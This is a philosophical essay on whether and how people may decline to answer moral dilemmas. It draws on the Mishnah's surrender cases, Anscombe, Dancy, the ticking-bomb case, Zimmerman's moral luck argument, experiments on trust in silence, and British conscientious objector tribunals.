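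In the Mishnah's next case, gentiles threaten to rape a whole group of women unless they hand over one of their number to be raped. The women must not hand anyone over, even though all of them will suffer. Nobody suggests an equivalent of the rock, and Joshua agrees with Eliezer. Bartenura's commentary, which *Mishnayos Terumos Perek 8 Mishnah 12* prints beside the text, explains that one does not set aside one life to save another.

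In the version in the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, gentiles threaten to kill a whole group of people unless the group gives up one member to be killed. In the translation in Sefaria's *Tosefta Terumot*, they must all die "rather than surrendering even one soul of Israel". But if the gentiles have named a particular person, as happened with Sheba son of Bichri, the group should surrender him.

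In the second book of Samuel, Sheba led a revolt against King David and fled to the town of Abel of Beth-maacah. David's army besieged the town until a woman there gave the soldiers Sheba's head.

Whether the gentiles name someone or will take anybody, everyone dies if the group refuses, including the person it would have handed over. A plausible explanation for the exception is that when the gentiles name the victim, the group does not have to choose one itself.

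*Jerusalem Talmud Terumot 8:11, 46b* (Wilfand, 2023) describes a disagreement between two third-century rabbis about how far the exception goes. Shimon ben Laqish held that the group may surrender the named person only if he is already guilty of a capital crime, as Sheba was when he rebelled against the house of David. Yohanan held that the demand for him by name is enough, whether or not he is guilty. According to Saul Lieberman, they were arguing about what Sheba's story teaches.

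The Talmud follows this with a story. The Romans were looking for Ulla bar Qoshev, who fled to Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi in Lod. Soldiers surrounded the town and threatened to destroy it unless they got him. The rabbi persuaded Ulla to let himself be handed over, then gave him to the Romans. The prophet Elijah, who had regularly appeared to the rabbi, stopped coming. After the rabbi fasted several times, Elijah came back and asked whether he should reveal himself to informers. The rabbi protested that he had followed the teaching. Elijah asked whether that was the law of the pious.

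Ulla had been named and had agreed to go, and the whole town was at stake. Wilfand reads the story to mean that the rabbi acted within the law but deserves criticism for falling short of a higher standard. An act can therefore be permissible and still open to reproach, which may be part of what people mean when they will not say that Jim should shoot.

### Saying no to the act and declining the question

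The rabbis had a strict prohibition but still answered the question. They accepted the threat as stated, without suggesting that the gentiles might be bluffing, and ruled that everyone must die. An absolutist can likewise answer the surgeon's case by saying "let the five die". Refusing to do something terrible is not a reason to avoid saying what ought to be done, and when there are only two options, ruling out one leaves the other as the answer.

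When there are more than two options, ruling one out is only part of an answer, but Anscombe explained why it may be the most anyone should give. She admired casuistry, the practice of working out how moral rules apply to particular cases. She wrote that a casuist asks whether an act would be permissible, and may speak against it without prescribing another, because the real circumstances may offer possibilities that nobody imagined. "Do not execute him, and I can't tell you what to do instead" is a good reply to the hydrogen bomb case as her questioner described it.

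Anscombe's view gives much less support to people who refuse to discuss the passer-by at the switch. She defended a ban on choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end, and she insisted that foreseeing a death differs from intending it. The surgeon needs the young man's organs, and the man on the footbridge has to be pushed into the trolley's path to stop it. But the passer-by doesn't need the man on the side track to die, and would be glad if he jumped clear. Someone who holds her view still has to work out whether turning the trolley is unjust.

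People can also consider a wrong without endorsing it. Anscombe herself considered the execution in some detail, down to the faked escape. Near the end of her essay she even allowed that, in the everyday sense of "ought", we can reasonably ask whether one might ever need to commit injustice. She wrote that people will give different answers, and that one of them will simply call it a disgraceful thing to recommend. Her remark about the corrupt mind is about someone who *really* thinks the matter open, so it does not apply to a student who supposes it open for an hour to see what follows, unless such exercises change what students are willing to do. Anscombe thought they did, and Williams thought they might. This is a psychological claim, and experiments on how observers judge people who weigh forbidden trades do not test it, because they measure what the observers think of those people.

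The rabbinic discussion can be read as evidence for either side. Generations of scholars examined the ruling closely without giving it up, which fits Anscombe's remark that casuistry may stretch a point at the edges but will not destroy the centre. But the exception for a named person, which Yehoshua ben Levi relied on, is the sort of concession she feared.

Critics add that someone who has never thought about such cases will be unprepared for a real one. Anscombe could answer that a firm prohibition is the best preparation, because a frightened person holding a gun is badly placed to work out what justice requires. This is a good defence of having rules, but somebody must first think about terrible cases to decide what the rules should be. The people of Lod needed to know whether it mattered that the Romans had asked for Ulla by name, and someone who had always found the subject unthinkable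 could not have told them. Thinking ahead also makes it easier to find the third course Anscombe hopes for, since the official most likely to think of faking an escape is one who has already considered how he would respond to such a demand.

A sense that something is unthinkable can also be mistaken. Anscombe lists acts that the Hebrew-Christian ethic forbids whatever the consequences, including killing the innocent, treachery, idolatry and sodomy. Many people who share her horror at the first two would say that sodomy is not wrong at all, and they could hardly have reached that view if everyone had refused to discuss it. Declining to argue may still be reasonable when the other person wants help to commit the act, or has heard the reasons and is only trying to wear you down. It is harder to justify when someone sincerely wants to know why the act is wrong, because telling them they have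 a corrupt mind does not answer their question.

Williams's monstrous situations are the best candidates for refusing to give any verdict. A person can understand the question of whether it would be worse to massacre seven million people or seven million and one, and still think that answering it would be grotesque. But this response depends on the enormity of the case, and few dilemmas come near it. Williams did not count Jim's dilemma as a monstrous situation, although twenty people face execution in it, and he was willing to say what Jim should probably do.

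## The view that some cases do not deserve a verdict

Williams's man finds certain questions too monstrous to answer. Other people decline because they think the case is poor evidence and that nobody could learn much from any verdict they gave. Similarly, a doctor may refuse to interpret a reading from a broken thermometer even though she wants to know whether the patient has a fever.

### Details that are missing

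Jonathan Dancy, a particularist philosopher, thinks that there are few if any true moral principles and that good moral judgement does not need them. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), he asked what entitles anyone to argue from an imaginary case to a real one. The usual procedure is to decide what would be right in the imaginary case, work out which features make it right, and apply the resulting principle to real situations with the same features. Dancy called this hopeless, because a real situation has other features too, and any of them may change how much the shared ones matter.

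Dancy's later work gives this example. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you. If an author wrote only that I had borrowed the book, every reader would judge that I had a reason to return it to you, and none could tell from the story that this verdict depended on the book not having been stolen.

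Dancy also asked what kind of duty a story is meant to establish. W. D. Ross had distinguished prima facie duties, which other duties can outweigh, from duty proper, which is what a person ought to do all things considered. If the surgeon's story establishes only a prima facie duty not to kill, it leaves open what to do when other duties conflict with that one. If it is meant to establish a duty proper, every unmentioned detail about the hospital might matter.

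Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, explains that Dancy does think invented cases can serve as "reminders". The case of the borrowed book reminds us that ownership can matter, so we can then look out for it. Jackson thinks particularists can learn more than this from invented cases, and draws on John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how.

Dancy's argument is strongest against people who want to apply a principle drawn from an imagined case to real ones. It does less to protect a theory from refutation, since one counterexample can refute a theory however much other cases differ from it. Missing details can still make a counterexample unclear, because "a surgeon could save five people by killing one" describes many possible situations, and a reader may think the killing wrong in most of them and be unsure about a few. Describing one situation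 more fully can usually solve this problem.

### Worlds where other rules would apply

Adding detail helps less when the case is outlandish. Jakob Elster (2011) pointed out that readers of such a case have to imagine both the strange fact and how moral norms would differ in a world where it was true.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's people-seeds, which Dowding discusses, show how hard this can be. In the case, which Thomson used in her defence of abortion, seeds that grow into people drift through the air and take root in carpets. You put mesh over your windows, but one screen is defective and a seed gets in. Does the person-plant have a right to stay? Thomson meant the defective screen to be like failed contraception. Dowding asks whether these plants really are people, and whether they mix with people born in the ordinary way. Elster's point suggests also asking what laws and customs people would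 have in a town where anyone's open window might let in a child. The town would probably have laws about mesh, and perhaps a public nursery for seedlings, and its residents might think it reckless to open a window on a warm evening. Readers who rely on our own casual attitude to windows are applying rules that such a town would not have.

Dowding concludes that anyone who tells a fantastic story must accept questions about it. This seems right, but a general ban on strange cases would not be neutral either. Walsh (2020), in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, discusses the claim that being born later cannot harm anyone, because the child born later would be a different person. Walsh argues that people can maintain this claim only if they rule certain bizarre cases inadmissible. Someone who refuses to discuss bizarre cases may therefore be protecting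 a conclusion, so they need a reason for excluding those cases that does not depend on that conclusion. Walsh sketches a model for deciding which cases to admit.

James Wilson (2016), in *Internal and External Validity in Thought Experiments*, sorted such complaints using two terms from experimental science. A case has internal validity to the extent that readers can judge the intended question without confusion or bias. It has external validity to the extent that a correct verdict carries over to other situations. A case can have internal validity without external validity, just as a well-run drug trial can provide little evidence about patients older than the ones it enrolled.

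One of Wilson's examples comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Somebody throws an innocent man down a well while you are standing at the bottom. He will crush you to death, but your body will break his fall and he will live. You have a ray gun that can disintegrate him on the way down, and the question is whether you may fire it. A reader might doubt that anyone could know the man would survive, or wonder whether you could flatten yourself against the wall. If she says "fire" because she half believes he will die anyway, she has judged a different case, which is a failure of internal validity.

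Suppose she accepts every detail and is right that you may fire. It still may not follow that you may shoot a driver who has had a seizure at the wheel and is heading towards you. The driver chose to get into the car, you might be able to jump out of the way, and shooting him might not stop the car. Any of these differences could change the answer, so the verdict's external validity is uncertain even if its internal validity is perfect.

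Wilson also discusses a case of Frances Kamm's, about a person whose arms are so long that they can reach a child drowning at the far end of India. Kamm was asking whether distance affects our duty to rescue strangers. In ordinary life, a child who is far away is also out of reach. The long arms separate distance from reach, which is the kind of control that defenders of invented cases admire. But they also raise the question of how many people have such arms. If everybody did, hundreds of millions of people could reach the same child, and there would presumably be some rule about who should act. If only one person did, she would be on call for rescues across an entire country at all times. Her duty might well differ between these two situations, so Kamm's readers need to decide which one they are judging, and they probably don't notice this.

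### Knowing exactly what will happen

The people in the trolley stories have ordinary bodies, and a runaway tram is an ordinary danger, but everyone knows an unusual amount about the situation. The passer-by is certain that the five will die if he does nothing, that the switch works, and that the one man cannot get away.

Allen Wood, a scholar of Kant, attacked the trolley cases in a commentary printed in Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). He thought they did moral philosophy more harm than good because they leave out considerations that would be decisive in reality. For instance, railways keep bystanders away from switches, and the law forbids tampering with them. A real passer-by would not know where the side track led or whether another train was coming, which is a large part of why the law exists. When a case stipulates that the passer-by knows everything, the law looks like a technicality,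 and readers forget that they would want him to obey it.

The legal scholar Barbara Fried objected that philosophers were studying the wrong kind of harm by concentrating on "an oddball set of cases at the margins of human activity" (quoted in Crain 2023, *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*). She argued that, outside crime and war, nearly all harm to others comes from seemingly permissible acts, such as driving down a street or fixing a roof, that carry a small risk of hurting someone who cannot be identified in advance.

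In Fried's own trolley problem, the question is whether to spend $5 billion on safety measures that would reduce deaths and serious injuries from one in every 10 million trolley trips to one in every 12 million. The measures would prevent one casualty in every 60 million trips. If the trolleys made 600 million trips before the equipment wore out, the money would prevent ten casualties, at $500 million each. A principle about when you may kill one person to save five gives no guidance here, because nobody is choosing a victim. Forbidding every act that might kill somebody would not help either, because then nobody could drive.

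Scientists also make unrealistic assumptions, but Dowding argues that they can correct for them. Engineers use the principle of the lever, which assumes a rigid beam and no friction, and they can put the friction back in and calculate how far off the simple prediction was. Nobody can do this with a story. Even if you are sure that the passer-by may turn the trolley when he is certain of the result, you have no formula for how the verdict changes when he is only 70 per cent sure. Dowding concludes that verdicts on cases built on certainty do not carry over to the actual world at all. That may go a little far, since people do make reasonable guesses about how much certainty matters, but they have to argue for these guesses separately.

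### The ticking bomb

A case about torture has caused the most trouble outside philosophy departments. The police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and only torture will make him reveal where it is in time to save thousands of people. Most readers agree that torture would be permissible. Some writers have used the case to argue that real governments should be allowed to torture.

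The author has stipulated at least four things: the police have the right captive, the bomb is real and about to explode, torture will produce the truth in time, and no other method would. An actual interrogator has to estimate how likely each of these is, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the estimates. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Stipulation | Chance that all hold so far, at 90% each | A less generous estimate | Chance that all hold so far, on that estimate |
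|---|---|---|---|
| The captive knows where the bomb is | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| The bomb is real and about to explode | 81% | 70% | 56% |
| Torture gets the truth in time | 73% | 30% | 17% |
| Nothing else would work | 66% | 50% | 8% |

Even if each stipulation is 90 per cent likely, the whole story is true only about two-thirds of the time. On the less generous estimate, it is true about one time in twelve. If officials tortured a hundred people on evidence of that quality, they would expect to prevent about eight explosions that nothing else could have prevented. Twenty of the hundred would not know where any bomb was and would have no way of proving it.

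Anyone who gave up the principle that torture is always wrong after hearing the story cannot use this arithmetic to restore it. Holding that principle means saying that torture would be wrong even if all four probabilities were 100 per cent, and many absolutists do say so.

The arithmetic also does not prove that every real act of torture would be wrong. An 8 per cent chance of saving a thousand people saves 80 lives on average, and someone who cares only about expected lives may think this easily justifies torture. But they can no longer rely on readers' reactions to the original case, in which the police torture one guilty man once. They now have to defend torturing a man who may well know nothing, for a result that will probably not come, and far fewer people find that obviously right. They also have to count harms that the original case leaves out, such as those done by false leads, and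 by training people to torture and keeping them ready for the next bomb.

The arithmetic does refute the step from the story to a policy, because a policy applies to everyone officials believe is hiding a bomb, including the people they are wrong about. Spino (2012), in *Defusing Dangers of Imaginary Cases*, argues that the ticking bomb has no value as a counterexample to policies against torture, though he thinks such cases still have an important role. Davis, in *Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, was also concerned with how defenders of torture use invented cases, and wanted philosophers to be more cautious about treating them as proof. Replying to the ticking bomb with "you would never be that sure" therefore evades the question of whether torture is always wrong in principle, but it is one of the best answers to the question of whether to legalise torture.

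### Crain's three complaints and a reply

Much of this came up again in a recent exchange in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Crain criticised the "trolley method", his term for using short, heavily stipulated dilemmas, whether or not they involve trolleys.

Crain's first complaint was that trolley cases involve death, while most of moral life consists of things like visiting elderly parents, listening properly and not passing on gossip. He accepted that terrible choices do happen, and mentioned an event in Colombia in 1987 that closely resembled Jim's predicament. But he thought the method was badly suited to everyday ethics, where there is usually no emergency and at least one option is fine, and where counting is often out of place. A good friend, for example, would not decide how long lunch should last by calculating when the next minute would be better spent on something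 else.

His second complaint was that the decision-makers in these stories only seem anonymous. Wilson had written that authors expect readers to add only "colour and detail that is morally irrelevant", but Crain thinks readers add details that matter and don't notice. He asks his students whether an unarmed bystander called Smith must intervene in a violent attack, and most say yes. Then he makes the bystander an elderly grandfather with a cane, or a 100-pound woman whose much larger husband is being beaten, and most say no. When he asks them to describe Smith, they overwhelmingly describe an able-bodied man, although he never mentioned Smith's sex or age. Crain does not present this as a rigorous experiment.

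Crain's third complaint was that trolley cases misrepresent what deciding is like. In these cases the agent makes one isolated choice, free of outside influence and fully aware of what he is doing, but people rarely decide anything that way.

Stoner and Swartwood (2025) replied in *In Defense of the Trolley Method* that Crain had overlooked the purpose of the cases, which is to change particular beliefs, most often by eliciting a judgement from the reader that conflicts with one of them. The cases are not meant to model how people decide. Stoner and Swartwood compare this with medicine. A randomised trial of a cancer drug looks nothing like a conversation between an oncologist and a patient, and nobody objects to that. The trial improves what the oncologist believes about the drug, and she then draws on those beliefs in the conversation.

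This disposes of Crain's third complaint, at least where a case serves as a counterexample, as the surgeon's story does.

Stoner and Swartwood use a story by Peter Unger to show that cases with extreme stakes can bear on everyday ethics, which Crain had denied. Bob has put his retirement savings into a Bugatti, an expensive sports car, and has parked it just beyond the end of a railway siding. A train is about to hit a child on the main track. Bob could divert the train into the siding, where it would destroy the car, but he lets the child die. Nearly everybody thinks this is monstrous. That judgment conflicts with a belief many of the same people hold, that large sacrifices for strangers are always optional, and this belief affects ordinary decisions such as how they budget each month.

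They add an analogy with the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, the host (who knows where the prize is) opens another door with nothing behind it, and you may then switch to the remaining one. You should switch, but many people think it makes no difference. The advantage of switching is obvious when there are a hundred doors and the host opens ninety-eight empty ones, and this helps people see that they should also switch when there are three.

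The analogy is weaker than it looks. With any number of doors, switching wins unless your first guess was right, so it wins two times in three with three doors and ninety-nine times in a hundred with a hundred. The same calculation covers both games, so we know the hundred-door game is a reliable guide to the three-door one. No such calculation covers both Bob's choice and a monthly budget. Bob can save one child, once, and he is certain to succeed. Dowding makes a similar point about Peter Singer's story of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If you passed the pond every day and found a new child in it each time, you might do better to get people to help you build a fence. Unger's case may refute the belief that large sacrifices are never required, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should give away this month.

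The reply to the complaint about anonymity partly succeeds. Stoner and Swartwood rewrite the transplant case around Sara, a thirty-seven-year-old divorced mother of two with student loans and difficult parents, and then ask whether she should murder a bystander to save five patients. Her biography obviously makes no difference, but the grandfather's cane made a great deal of difference to Crain's students. Stoner and Swartwood say that the original bystander case was underdescribed, and that an author who leaves out details that matter has written a bad case. That answers Crain's attack on the method as a whole, but it also concedes much of his point. Somebody now has to check, case by case, whether the agent's age or strength affects the verdict, and an author who pictures the same young man as his readers may not think to do so.

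Crain also worried that students come away believing that ethics is only about emergencies. Stoner and Swartwood answered that teachers should explain the method better, but neither side has measured what students believe afterwards.

Fried's objection largely stands. Stoner and Swartwood show that trolley cases can serve the purpose philosophers give them, but Fried objected to the choice of that purpose. A philosopher might test her beliefs against a hundred cases, remove every conflict she finds, and still have no idea how much risk she may impose on strangers by driving to work, because none of the cases involved risk.

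### Telling an objection from an evasion

Dowding asks critics of an invented case to explain how its author is using it and why that use fails. Anyone who declines to give a verdict should likewise be able to say which stipulation matters and how their answer would change without it.

The critic of the ticking bomb can do this easily. She says certainty matters, and that she would permit torture if she were sure of all four facts but not if there were a one-in-twelve chance that all four were true. Crain's students can too, since they would require a strong young man to step in but not a grandfather with a cane. Someone who says only that trolleys have emergency brakes cannot, unless he also says what the passer-by should do if the brakes fail. Scott Alexander's friend named a stipulation, the matching tissue, but would not say what he thought of killing the traveller if the tissue did match.

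The test would be unfair to two kinds of honest objector if it were applied too strictly. One is the reader who cannot imagine the case well enough to have a verdict. She can't say how her answer would change, because she doesn't have one, but she can say which part of the case she couldn't imagine. Unlike "This is silly," the objection "I don't know whether everyone in this world has arms like that, and it would matter" is a specific complaint that Kamm could respond to.

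The other is the particularist, who suspects that some missing detail would reverse the verdict but does not know which. He should have to name at least one candidate, as Dancy did with the stolen book. Otherwise he could make the same objection to any case, including real ones. Newspaper reports and witness statements also leave things out, and juries still have to reach verdicts.

A fair objection does not always end the discussion. If a critic rejects the ticking-bomb case because it assumes a certainty nobody ever has, the questioner can ask instead about a prisoner who is 80 per cent likely to know where the bomb is and 30 per cent likely to reveal it under torture. The critic can't make the same objection to the new case, which is much closer to the decision a real official would face.

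## The view that a refuser can be judged by the choice they would have made

On the fourth view, we can judge someone who refuses to choose by what they would have done, whether or not they tell us. Someone who won't say what the passer-by should do, for example, might still throw the switch if they were standing next to it. In conversation, this view is usually an accusation ("you'd do it too, you just won't admit it"). Philosophers argue for it more carefully, starting from luck.

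### The argument from luck

Most people never have to decide whether to kill one person to save five. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this kind of luck circumstantial. *Moral Luck*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, quotes him as saying that factors beyond our control largely determine "the moral tests we face". A man who would have been a coward in danger may never face any, and his moral record will be better as a result. In Nagel's main example, someone who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930, and lived there harmlessly, might have become an officer in a Nazi concentration camp if he had stayed.

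Nagel thought that we judge people by what they actually do, and that this conflicts with our belief that nobody deserves blame for bad luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this belief the Control Principle, which holds, roughly, that we can assess people morally only for what is within their control. Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, keep the principle and deny that a reckless driver who happens to kill somebody is more to blame than one who happens not to.

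Michael Zimmerman took the principle further in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002). Applied to dilemmas, his argument goes like this:

1. It is a matter of luck whether a person ever faces a given choice.
2. Luck makes no difference to how much blame or credit a person deserves.
3. So if two people would freely have made the same choice in the same circumstances, they deserve equal blame or credit, even if only one of them ever had to choose.
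4. A person who declines to answer a dilemma would have chosen one of the options if they had faced it.
5. So that person deserves as much blame or credit as somebody who did face it and chose that option.

A standard example has two judges who would both freely take a bribe if offered one. Somebody bribes the first, but nobody ever approaches the second. On Zimmerman's view, they are equally blameworthy.

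The second judge has not done anything, so this sounds absurd at first. Zimmerman's answer was to separate how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. He imagined two gunmen, George, who shoots his victim dead, and Georg, whose bullet hits a passing bird instead. Only George is responsible for a death, but Georg is just as much to blame. The judge whom nobody bribed is a more extreme case. He is not to blame for anything, but on Zimmerman's view he is as blameworthy as his colleague because of what he would have done.

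Zimmerman was writing about people who never get the opportunity to do wrong. Extending his conclusion to people who decline a question has the odd implication that keeping quiet may hide a person's guilt but can't reduce it. If one student says "I would push the man off the bridge" and her silent classmate would also push him, neither has pushed anybody. The two are equally open to judgement, and her answer has only made it easier to find out what she is like.

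The argument also applies to a great many people, since nearly everyone would do something terrible if they were frightened enough or had grown up among people who thought it normal. A defender could say that only situations close to a person's real life count. But luck partly determines which situations those are, and the argument was supposed to stop luck from making a difference.

### Whether there is a fact about what someone would have done

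The argument assumes there is a definite answer to what the refuser would have chosen. Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, doubted that there could be one if people are free. His example comes from the first book of Samuel, where David has rescued the town of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to besiege it to capture him. David asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both questions, so David leaves. Saul never besieges the town, and the men of Keilah never have the chance to hand David over.

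Jesuit theologians of the late sixteenth century cited this story to prove that God knew what Saul would freely have done if David had stayed. Adams asked what could make it true that Saul would have besieged the town. The siege itself couldn't, because it never happened. Nor did David's staying logically entail a siege. If earlier causes had made the siege inevitable, it would not have been free in the sense that Adams and the Jesuits had in mind. Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the town, because a free person can change his mind or act out of character.

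The Jesuit Francisco Suárez argued that one of two claims must be true, either that Saul would have attacked if David had stayed or that he would not have. Adams replied that we can deny both claims by saying that Saul might or might not have attacked.

If Adams is right, it is neither true that a particular refuser would have pushed the man off the footbridge nor true that they wouldn't have. Their tendencies only make one choice more likely than the other. Zimmerman's comparison then fails, because it needs two people who would have done the same thing.

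A natural reply is that we are often quite sure what somebody would have done. Adams raised an example of this himself. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher, though free to refuse, would surely have sold it to him. Adams thought that either there must have been a tiny chance of refusal, which we normally ignore, or the butcher's character would have caused him to sell the meat. He admitted that he was not altogether happy with either answer. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, pointed out that Adams had not proved that statements like the one about Saul are always false, though Otte conceded that he had not proved they could be true.

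Adams's objection also depends on what he means by freedom. Many philosophers think that a choice can be free even if the person's character and situation cause it. If so, Saul's character and situation could have settled what he would have done, and the same goes for the refuser. People who hold this view can keep Zimmerman's argument, but they still have to find out what the refuser would have done.

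Adams did accept one kind of claim about choices that nobody made. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a mayor of Boston accepts a bribe of $35,000, and it seems clear that he would also have accepted $36,000. Adams thought this was true because the mayor did take a bribe, and an extra thousand dollars would not have made him less likely to accept it. Similarly, if someone has pushed a man off a bridge to save five people, we can say that they would have done it to save six. But a refuser has made no such choice, so we have no comparable basis for saying what they would have chosen.

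One could instead judge refusers by what they would probably have chosen. Adams remarked that knowing what Saul would probably do was enough for a prudent David to act on. It might also be enough for a hospital deciding whether to hire a surgeon who won't say what he thinks about killing patients for their organs. But David wronged nobody by leaving Keilah on a guess. Blaming people for what they would probably have done is harder to defend, because some of them would not have done it.

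### Judging acts, characters and beliefs

Even if there is a fact about what the refuser would have done, it is only a fact about their character. A judge who takes a bribe cheats the people in his courtroom, and they can demand that he explain himself, apologise and pay them back. Nobody has such a complaint against a judge who would have taken a bribe but was never offered one. We can think he is corruptible, and keep him away from important cases, without holding him responsible for corruption.

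Zimmerman can answer that the judge has no victims only because of luck, and this is persuasive when somebody has already decided to act. In James Rachels's story, Jones was ready to drown the child, but the child drowned by accident. Few people would think better of Jones for that. But a person who declines to discuss the footbridge has usually never intended to push anyone. At most they have an untested tendency, which may change before it is tested. Somebody who suspects that they would behave badly under pressure can also avoid the pressure, and deserves some credit for doing so.

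It is also unclear what a questioner would learn if the refuser answered. "I would turn the trolley" often means "I think turning the trolley is right". The squeamish utilitarian whom J. J. C. Smart described would say that the sheriff ought to frame the innocent man but, if he were the sheriff, would let the man go. Experiments are needed to find out whether answers to dilemmas predict conduct, but in principle what people say they would do can differ completely from what they do.

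The questioner could therefore drop the claim about what the refuser would do and judge them by what they believe. This avoids Adams's objection, because the person already has the belief and no one needs to work out what would happen at an imaginary switch. But the questioner then loses the argument from luck, which was about people who never face a choice and is irrelevant if we are only asking what they think. Some refusers also have no belief to report, and a person who says "I don't know whether he may push the man" may be telling the truth.

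### What a refusal reveals

So far the refuser's choice has been treated as known. In practice, questioners have to infer it, and the refusal itself may be a clue. The invented numbers below show how this inference works.

Suppose that 100 people hear a version of the trolley case with a lever, and that 50 of them would pull it. Pulling it is slightly embarrassing to admit, so 30 per cent of those who would pull it refuse to say, compared with 10 per cent of those who wouldn't. That makes 20 refusers, of whom 15 would pull the lever. Learning that someone refused therefore raises the probability that they would pull it from 50 to 75 per cent.

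The inference depends entirely on the difference between the two refusal rates, and on how common each choice was to begin with.

| Share of people who would pull | Refusal rate among those who would | Refusal rate among those who wouldn't | Chance that a refuser would pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 25% |

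If people who would pull the lever and people who would leave it alone refuse to answer equally often, a refusal is no evidence of which choice the refuser would have made. If those who would leave it alone refuse more often because they hate being asked, a refusal is evidence that the refuser would not pull. And if only one person in ten would pull, a refuser probably wouldn't, even if people who would pull are three times as likely to refuse.

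The odds that a refuser would have pulled equal the odds that a person would pull, multiplied by the ratio of the refusal rates. In the first row of the table, the odds start at one to one and the ratio is three, so the odds for a refuser are three to one.

But the questioner doesn't know the refusal rates. In the original example, 35 people say that they would pull, 45 say that they wouldn't, and 20 say nothing. The true share who would pull could be anywhere from 35 per cent, if none of the silent people would, to 55 per cent, if all of them would. To calculate the refusal rates, the questioner needs to know how the refusers would have chosen, which is what they wanted to infer from the rates. An anonymous poll might help. If half of the same people say in private that they would pull the lever, and only 35 of the 100 say so aloud, then about 15 of the 20 refusers would probably pull but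 won't say so, assuming everyone answers the poll honestly.

The inference is weaker still when some refusers have no settled answer. If another 20 people refuse because they really have no idea what they would do, there are 40 refusers, and only 15 of them (38 per cent) would pull the lever.

People also behave differently once they know that silence looks suspicious. Those who would not pull have a reason to say so, and if their refusal rate falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, only one of them is left among the refusers. The chance that a refuser would pull rises to 94 per cent. The inference then looks very reliable, but the one remaining person who would not pull is likely to have a principle against answering. She may, for example, be a follower of Anscombe who thinks that nobody should treat the question as open, and others will wrongly suspect that she would pull.

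### Distrust of silence and distrust of hesitation

Observers draw conclusions from silence. In *When and Why "Staying Out of It" Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements* (2022), Ike Silver and Alex Shaw reported eleven experiments in which a total of 4,383 participants judged people who declined to take a side on a contentious issue. The materials included written scenarios, real press video, and economic games in which participants had money at stake.

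Observers could trust a person who declined to take a side less than one who openly took the side they disagreed with. They often assumed that the silent person secretly opposed them, and they became less willing to cooperate with that person or choose them as a partner. The effect depended on whether the silence seemed strategic. Observers did not distrust people who seemed to hold a real middle position, or who had no reason to worry about the impression they were making.

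Silver and Shaw's participants assumed that people with unwelcome views are more likely to keep quiet. That is often a sensible guess, but the experiments measured what observers believed about the silent person, and they don't establish how often those beliefs would be right in ordinary life.

An older set of experiments suggests that answering can be risky too. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator. In one dilemma, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on other things the hospital needed. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, the administrator could save only one of two sick boys. The researchers also varied which option he chose and whether he decided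 quickly and easily or slowly and with difficulty, which made eight versions of the story.

When the choice was between two boys, participants thought better of the administrator if he took his time, whichever boy he saved. When it was between Johnny and the money, they thought best of him if he saved Johnny at once, less of him if he hesitated before saving Johnny, and worst of him if he took a long time and kept the money.

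A person facing a dilemma can therefore lose trust by declining to take a side or by considering the sides too carefully. These results are compatible because observers in both cases were guessing what the person was privately willing to do. They took silence as a sign of hidden disagreement, and hesitation over Johnny as a sign that the administrator might let a child die to save money. Observers would presumably approve of someone who says "I won't even consider it" when asked to trade a child's life for money, but disapprove if the person says it about a political dispute and seems to be protecting themselves. Neither set of experiments shows how people judge someone who refuses to choose in a trolley problem. Tetlock's administrator always made a decision, and Silver and Shaw studied disputes in which observers had their own views and wanted to know who agreed with them.

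### The question British tribunals asked

After Britain introduced conscription in 1916, more than two thousand local tribunals heard applications for exemption, including those of conscientious objectors. To help decide whether to exempt an objector, tribunals often posed a hypothetical dilemma, asking what he would do if a German soldier attacked his mother or sister.

It was hard to give a good answer. According to Peace News' *The History Column*, a man who said he would defend her was no conscientious objector, and one who said he would do nothing was a cad. According to The Men Who Said No's *The 'won't-fight-funks'*, the man who said he would do nothing was instead assumed to be lying. A tribunal that calls him a cad believes his answer and thinks badly of him for it, while one that calls him a liar claims to know better than he does what he would do.

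If both answers count against the applicant, his answer cannot show whether he is sincere. "I would defend her" can be evidence that a man is not a real pacifist only if "I would not" is some evidence that he is. A tribunal that would reject him either way has decided before he speaks. The suffragist Eva Gore-Booth saw several types of objector from the gallery, some nervous and some confident. She thought they were all sincere, but the tribunal dismissed them all as impostors.

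The No-Conscription Fellowship, which supported objectors, started coaching them on their answers. The Men Who Said No reports that it recommended a carefully worded statement about the difference between a soldier and a policeman, or between organised violence in war and reasonable force in peacetime. It also advised against long speeches and jokes. The advice was probably good, but it made the answers even less useful as evidence, since a man who gave the approved reply might only have learned it at a meeting.

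Some applicants barely replied, for reasons other than hiding their views. In one sample of 3,701 men who came before a tribunal, 2,870 had no schooling after the age of twelve, and many were bewildered by the speed and harshness of the questioning. A tribunal that took silence as a sign of guilt would have been judging these men on their education.

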